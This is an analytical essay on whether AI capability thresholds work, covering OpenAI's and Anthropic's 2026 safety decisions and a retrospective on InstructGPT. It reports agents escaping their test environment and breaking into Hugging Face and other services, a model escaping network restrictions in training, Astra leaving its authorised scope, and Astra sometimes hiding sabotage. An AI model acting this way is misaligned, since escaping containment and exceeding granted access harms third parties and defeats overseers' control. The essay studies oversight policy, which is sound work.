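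Despite the earlier Critical rating, OpenAI released a more specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. It was also rated Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. In practice, the rating determines who may use such a model and under what supervision, which can give defenders time to fix flaws before the ability spreads.

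### The Hugging Face breach happened below the Critical level

The breach of July 2026 is the strongest evidence that thresholds can miss a danger. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR later reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Forlini reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

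Neither model involved in the intrusion had a Critical rating. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High because in tests it could find flaws and parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target alone. The other was a research prototype. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the prototype's activities were the main driver of the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype, so a threshold that applied only at release would not have covered it.

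The breach does not prove that Sol's rating was wrong. Sol was not the main attacker, many agents were working together, and Hugging Face may have been easier to break into than the targets in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI had also switched off its production safeguards for testing. It later tested them against the attack and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI had suitable precautions for a High model but did not apply them in testing, where the harm began.

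This is still a failure of the overall scheme. Agents inside OpenAI used the same abilities that customers got from Sol, but with fewer safeguards. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every evaluation that involved tools. It extended monitoring to models of Sol's ability only after an attack on another company. This change effectively lowered the capability level at which internal precautions begin.

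### Decisions based on behaviour

OpenAI's later decisions depended more on how a model behaved than on how capable it was. In late September, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since said it held Astra back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had already released one model at the Critical level, so a Critical rating alone could not explain why it withheld Astra.

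The 11-day halt in September had a similar cause. A model had escaped network restrictions during training, but no model had crossed a new capability threshold. OpenAI has since built a control system that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that the more capable a model is, the better it has to behave. A weak model that ignores instructions is a nuisance, but a model that can break into well-protected systems has to stay within its limits almost every time. OpenAI reasoned this way about Astra when it required new alignment tests before staff could use the model widely. On this view, crossing the threshold triggers a stricter test of behaviour, and the result determines what happens next.

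The reply is convincing, but if ability and behaviour both matter, crossing a capability threshold is a reason for a developer to look more closely and isn't enough to settle whether to stop. The halt in September also shows that a developer needs other triggers, such as a model's attempt to get round a security control, which can require action the same day.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

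In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. The company now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards but moved protection against theft of the weights by hostile states to the industry recommendations.

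Williams and Freund found that even the first version of the promise had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Many readers nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

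Anthropic's main argument for the change is that one company cannot solve a problem created by several. If it stopped development alone, it says, less careful companies would set the pace, and it might lose its ability to do safety research. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

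Whether one company's pause reduces the danger depends on how competitors respond. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful company's next model adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitor's model adds three. If the careful company stops and the competitor wins its customers, grows faster and adds five points, the total rises from four to five. If the competitor adds only 3.5, the total falls and the pause has helped. Anthropic's argument assumes something like the first case, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

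Another reason for the change is that if crossing a threshold leads to expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive to decide that its model has not crossed it. This is a particular problem when test results are ambiguous, as they have been in biology.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but later became more positive. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer a company that admits this to one that leaves a promise in its policy but won't fulfill it. They also welcome the regular risk reports, because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain its decisions to continue. They argue that a company that left the promise in place and used the exception would have had a reason to understate the risk its model added.

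But Williams and Freund remain concerned that a report of high risk will not attract the public scrutiny, and perhaps the regulators, that a broken promise to pause would have. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without publishing similar reports. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on safety or board approval for its most capable models.

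One change removed a threshold that Anthropic might have reached soon. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so the earlier requirement no longer exists.

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have switched roles. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards described in the report.

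### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic then slowed down too. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. He said it could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors, according to Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

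Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

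This six-week delay complicates the argument from competition, because it shows that a leading company evidently has some freedom to slow down. Anthropic accepted the delay nine months after saying that it could not be expected to stop alone, and its competitors had not agreed to do the same. The two positions are compatible, since a six-week delay is much easier to bear than an indefinite pause.

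It also came before training, when MIRI and others think precautions matter most. But Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before the next run, which is closer to asking for evidence of safety in advance. It did not say that a model had crossed a threshold. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

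Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Some employees at AI companies seem to share his concern. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their best internal models can be released safely.

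### Who makes the judgement

In each case, the company that built the model also decided whether it had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. At OpenAI, a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision, but that committee is part of the same organisation. The financial stakes are large. Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

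Outside testers can check some of the evidence. When OpenAI first said Astra might be Critical, it promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. After the breach, it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Outside testers can find mistakes, but the developer chooses when to ask for a review, and the testers can't stop a release.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" and the company has removed a significant amount from the public version. Williams and Freund describe the first condition as a very high bar, and say that without an outside review Anthropic is judging its own work. Anthropic answers that there are no well-established organisations to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them.

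Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could notice a change in a model's permissions or an unfavourable test result that the company did not publish. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that an agreement between the White House and the leading companies encourages similar steps. The agreement is voluntary, and access doesn't give an evaluator the power to overrule the company.

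The American government already has some informal influence. During the GPT-5.6 preview, only users the White House had approved could get access, as Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-5.6*. OpenAI also voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra. But as of August, the government had not publicly explained how its voluntary reviews would work, so nobody could predict what evidence would lead it to object.

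Existing state laws mostly require disclosure and let developers choose their capability thresholds. Amodei now proposes compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and would let regulators block training, internal use or release. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and stop models that passed them without matching improvements in safety, but he does not suggest where the thresholds should be. These proposals partly answer Williams and Freund's complaint that a company worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Companies would also no longer have an incentive to interpret their own thresholds generously, although a regulator would depend on the same uncertain tests.

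### How to learn whether thresholds work

The decisions so far suggest that thresholds have had a limited effect. Thresholds have led companies to prepare safeguards early and to apply them while still unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, usually at the time of release. They have contributed to slower development in one case, Astra's, where a serious breach was also a reason to slow down. The 11-day halt in September and Anthropic's delay in November had other causes.

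Companies could make the evidence much stronger by publishing the plans they had made before a model reached a threshold. If OpenAI had recorded Astra's intended release date and safeguards in July, outsiders could now compare them with what happened. They still couldn't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the breach using this comparison alone, but they could begin to with similar records for several models.

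A public list of incidents would help identify thresholds that are too high. For each incident, the company would state which models were involved, how it had rated them, and which safeguards were on. If most incidents involved models below a threshold with their safeguards working, the threshold would be too high. If most happened with the safeguards off, as at Hugging Face, the company should extend its precautions before it redefines its levels. Companies should also report the models they judged to be just below a threshold, because a record of crossings alone would omit the most important mistakes, which are models wrongly rated below the threshold.

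The clearest evidence would be a case where a threshold forced a company to do something it did not want to do. An outside body would have to make the judgement, or at least publish its own before the company announced a decision. Anthropic's next decision could be a smaller test if the company published the safety and security standard it wants to meet by January. Outsiders could then check whether it began training because it had met the standard or because the six weeks were over.

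## Why InstructGPT did not count as powerful

When Signer asked why InstructGPT would not be powerful, OpenAI had no capability threshold to measure it against. The table shows how the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, measures up against the six criteria that people have proposed since then. It also shows whether OpenAI could have known each answer before training, and how GPT-6 Astra compares.

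| Criterion | Verdict on InstructGPT | Could OpenAI have known before training? | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak: about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes, from the training plan | Very probably above 10^25 FLOP |
| Dangerous tasks | Weak, though hardly anyone tested it | Partly, by testing GPT-3 | Critical for cyberattacks |
| General autonomy | Weak: tasks of well under a minute | Mostly, from GPT-3's design | Tasks of about a working week |
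| Acting against overseers | Weak: poor at even simple plans | Partly, by testing GPT-3 | Can sometimes hide sabotage when told to |
| Expected harm | Low: people read its answers and decided what to do | Mostly, because OpenAI controlled access | Higher: it operates computers itself |
| Safety shown in advance | Not met: no proof existed | Yes | Not met: it is too capable at hacking for an inability argument |

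Only the demand for proof of safety would have stopped the run.

### The evidence for each verdict

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

C = 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the largest InstructGPT model, including the original training of GPT-3, took roughly a thirtieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ouyang and colleagues reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each) for GPT-3, 4.9 for training it to imitate the contractors, and 60 for reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning added about 1.8%. OpenAI could have calculated the total beforehand, but no government had chosen that threshold yet. A rule based on rank, like Hooker's, might have led to a different verdict, because GPT-3 was the largest model of its kind when it appeared.

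There is less evidence about dangerous tasks, because companies had not yet built the biological and hacking tests they use now. The best substitute is a later experiment in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so METR tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent. It failed all of the roughly 100 tasks in cybersecurity, programming, machine learning and general reasoning, even though the easiest take a person about a minute. A model that can't look up a simple fact on Wikipedia is very unlikely to break into a well-defended network on its own. But davinci-002 often failed because it couldn't write a command in the required format, even after a reminder, and InstructGPT might have done better at that.

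These failures are weaker evidence about whether InstructGPT could have advised someone on making a weapon, but its unreliability would have been an obstacle. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time. A novice following its laboratory procedure could not have told which steps were invented.

METR's original time horizons, reproduced on the web page *AI Doubling Rate*, were about 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5. InstructGPT was released between these two models. One of METR's shortest tasks was to choose which of four files was most likely to contain a password, and the answer was "credentials.txt". GPT-3's true horizon may be shorter than 9 seconds, because a random guess has a one-in-four chance of being right on some of these questions. A 40-hour working week is roughly 4,000 times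 as long as GPT-3.5's horizon, but the comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

GPT-3's design, which OpenAI knew before it began fine-tuning, helps explain the short horizon. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 English words, and InstructGPT kept this limit. By comparison, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that runs on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens, nearly 10,000 times that limit.

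Current models can't take in all of that text at once either, but they can keep notes, use tools and reason in writing. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that the longest tasks models can do without written reasoning are about 3 seconds for GPT-3 and 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Both figures are uncertain. The GPT-3 figure is at or below the limit of what the method can measure, and the range for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to about an hour. If these estimates are roughly right, much of current models' autonomy comes from written reasoning and tools. InstructGPT had little room for written reasoning and no access to tools.

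There is also no sign that InstructGPT could have kept up a plan against its overseers. Each episode of its reinforcement learning consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score, so the training never rewarded a plan that lasted beyond a single answer. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether GPT-3 and a close relative of InstructGPT could rearrange up to five toy blocks, which usually took eight moves or fewer. Both did poorly. The relative of InstructGPT did better than GPT-3, but its accuracy fell sharply with a different example plan in the prompt, which suggests that it was partly copying a pattern. A longer 2023 paper with the same main title found that even GPT-4 solved only about 34% of such puzzles. Failure on this test therefore doesn't rule out every kind of planning, but keeping up a long deception would probably be much harder than rearranging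 five blocks.

The expected harm from InstructGPT was low because it only produced text, and because OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers and could cut off anyone who misused the model. The most plausible harm would have come from people reading the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, so a propagandist could have used such a model to write false stories cheaply. That would be a real harm, but much less severe than the catastrophes that capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

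### The best argument available beforehand

Before the run, OpenAI could have answered Signer roughly as follows. Customers have used GPT-3 since June 2020, and nobody has caused a catastrophe with it. The new model will have the same design and need less than 2% more compute. Nobody knows how a system that takes in 1,500 words, has no tools and only writes text could cause a catastrophe. The new model is therefore very unlikely to cause one.

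This is an inability argument. It relies on the new model's similarity to one that people have already observed, rather than on tests for each dangerous ability. An earlier InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained only to imitate the contractors' answers, was an even closer comparison than GPT-3. Customers were already using it, and most of the prompts OpenAI collected came from them. OpenAI therefore mainly had to judge what reinforcement learning would add.

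The new training data was also unlikely to teach the model dangerous skills such as advanced virology. Of the prompts whose answers the contractors ranked, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and OpenAI generally told the contractors to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge.

These reasons justified going ahead, but they don't support a probability of catastrophe anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Suppose, hypothetically, that customers had sent GPT-3 ten billion prompts without a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, the chance of catastrophe could still be as high as 3 in ten billion per prompt. That is below Signer's limit, but the limit applies to the model as a whole, which might also receive ten billion prompts. Over that many prompts, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 95%. The record alone therefore could not have ruled out a large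 risk. Most of the reassurance came from knowing how little the system could do.

The record also came from a selected group of users. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so few customers were likely to be attackers. OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Brown and colleagues reported no successful cases and considered the threat from people with low or moderate skills "not immediate", but warned that much more reliable models could change this. A year earlier, OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), had cautioned that the best-resourced attackers, who have little reason to discuss their plans in public, were harder to analyse.

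InstructGPT's similarity to GPT-3 is reassuring only if GPT-3 was itself safe to train. The same argument doesn't apply to GPT-3, because it was much larger than any earlier model. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that performance improved fairly smoothly with size on most tasks. Those versions gave some indication of what the full model would do, but training it was still a large step beyond them.

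### Whether fine-tuning changed dangerous ability

The argument's weakest premise is that fine-tuning was a small step. It took little compute, but contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3. If so little training could make a model much more useful, it might also have made the model much more dangerous.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for text that, placed before a prompt, would make GPT-3 follow instructions better. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but to GPT-3 with the best of this text in only 71%, so the added text achieved part of what fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also made the model worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.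 The team reversed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the fine-tuning.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested the small model more directly, by asking models to follow written feedback and remove offensive words from a sentence. The InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 35.6% for the largest InstructGPT. This is only one task, and a harmless one, but it shows that people can prefer a small model's answers even though it lacks some of the large model's abilities.

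Fine-tuning may still have made the model more dangerous because, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse. When they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. In tasks based on a given text, InstructGPT made up information roughly half as often as GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had warned that this kind of improvement in reliability could increase misuse.

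How much fine-tuning added to the danger depends on what had been stopping people from doing harm. Someone who wanted thousands of abusive messages mainly needed a convenient tool, and InstructGPT was a better one than GPT-3. Someone who wanted a biological weapon needed knowledge and practical skill, and there is no evidence that fine-tuning supplied either. OpenAI's argument would have been stronger if it had compared the planned model with GPT-3 at its best, using good prompts and some task-specific training, because compute alone was a poor measure of how close the two models were.

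### Weakness and alignment

InstructGPT was safe mainly because it was too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever it or its user tried to do. A model that is safe because it is aligned might be able to cause one, but it would not try to and would ideally refuse to help someone else try.

In the plan that dkirmani reposted, OpenAI described the InstructGPT models as "quite far from fully aligned" and said they did not reliably refuse harmful tasks. This was partly deliberate, because the contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training. Jan Leike, one of the researchers who led the project, told Kahn that someone could easily teach InstructGPT to be more racist or sexist.

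Fine-tuning improved the model's behaviour in some ways. InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but the difference disappeared without that request. If InstructGPT had gained Astra's hacking ability with no other change, it would probably have helped attack a hospital if anyone had asked. The fact that InstructGPT caused no catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that training on human feedback would make a more capable model safe.

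OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its plan, saying it did not expect human feedback to be enough to align artificial general intelligence. It said its existing models were much easier to align because people could check most of their work and the models were not smarter than humans. It added that language models "aren't independent agents" by default and so do not pursue goals of their own. The plan Signer was commenting on therefore already contained part of the answer, though OpenAI had not presented these points as a reason why the earlier training run had been safe.

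### Which reasons still apply

Most of the reasons for thinking InstructGPT safe do not apply to current models. OpenAI promotes Astra's ability to operate a computer and take over time-consuming tasks, so the model can act before anyone has checked each step. It could also do serious harm in a known way, by attacking computer systems. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents did real damage during a test, with no customer involved. A developer can no longer assume that a model is harmless before release just because only contractors and researchers are reading its answers.

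Closeness in capability to an observed system is still useful evidence, but for the most capable models it is now often a reason for caution. OpenAI has already rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, so the developer of a planned model that is slightly stronger should presume that it will be at least as dangerous and have the safeguards ready before training starts. Closeness can still reassure a company that expects only to match a model that has proved harmless.

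Nanda was right that InstructGPT did not need the strictest precautions. Isolating it completely would have prevented the contractors from giving the feedback the research depended on, and would probably have removed very little risk. He was also right to limit his argument to weak systems. But "GPT-3 level" only summarized the case for safety, without separating the reasons that came from the model, such as its short memory, from those that came from how people used it.

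Signer asked for more certainty than anyone could have provided. Later in the thread, Signer said any number would be welcome, which was more reasonable. Even a rough estimate with reasons would have given others something to dispute.

Signer was right to object to relying on informal intuitions about safety when running increasingly capable systems. The intuition that InstructGPT was safe was correct, but it depended on several conditions, which later models stopped meeting at different times. If OpenAI had written down in 2022 that the model was safe because it had no tools, could take in only 1,500 words and left every action to a person, the company would have had a list of changes that should prompt a new assessment. It would have had to reassess safety as soon as a model could use tools, well before one could break into another company's systems.
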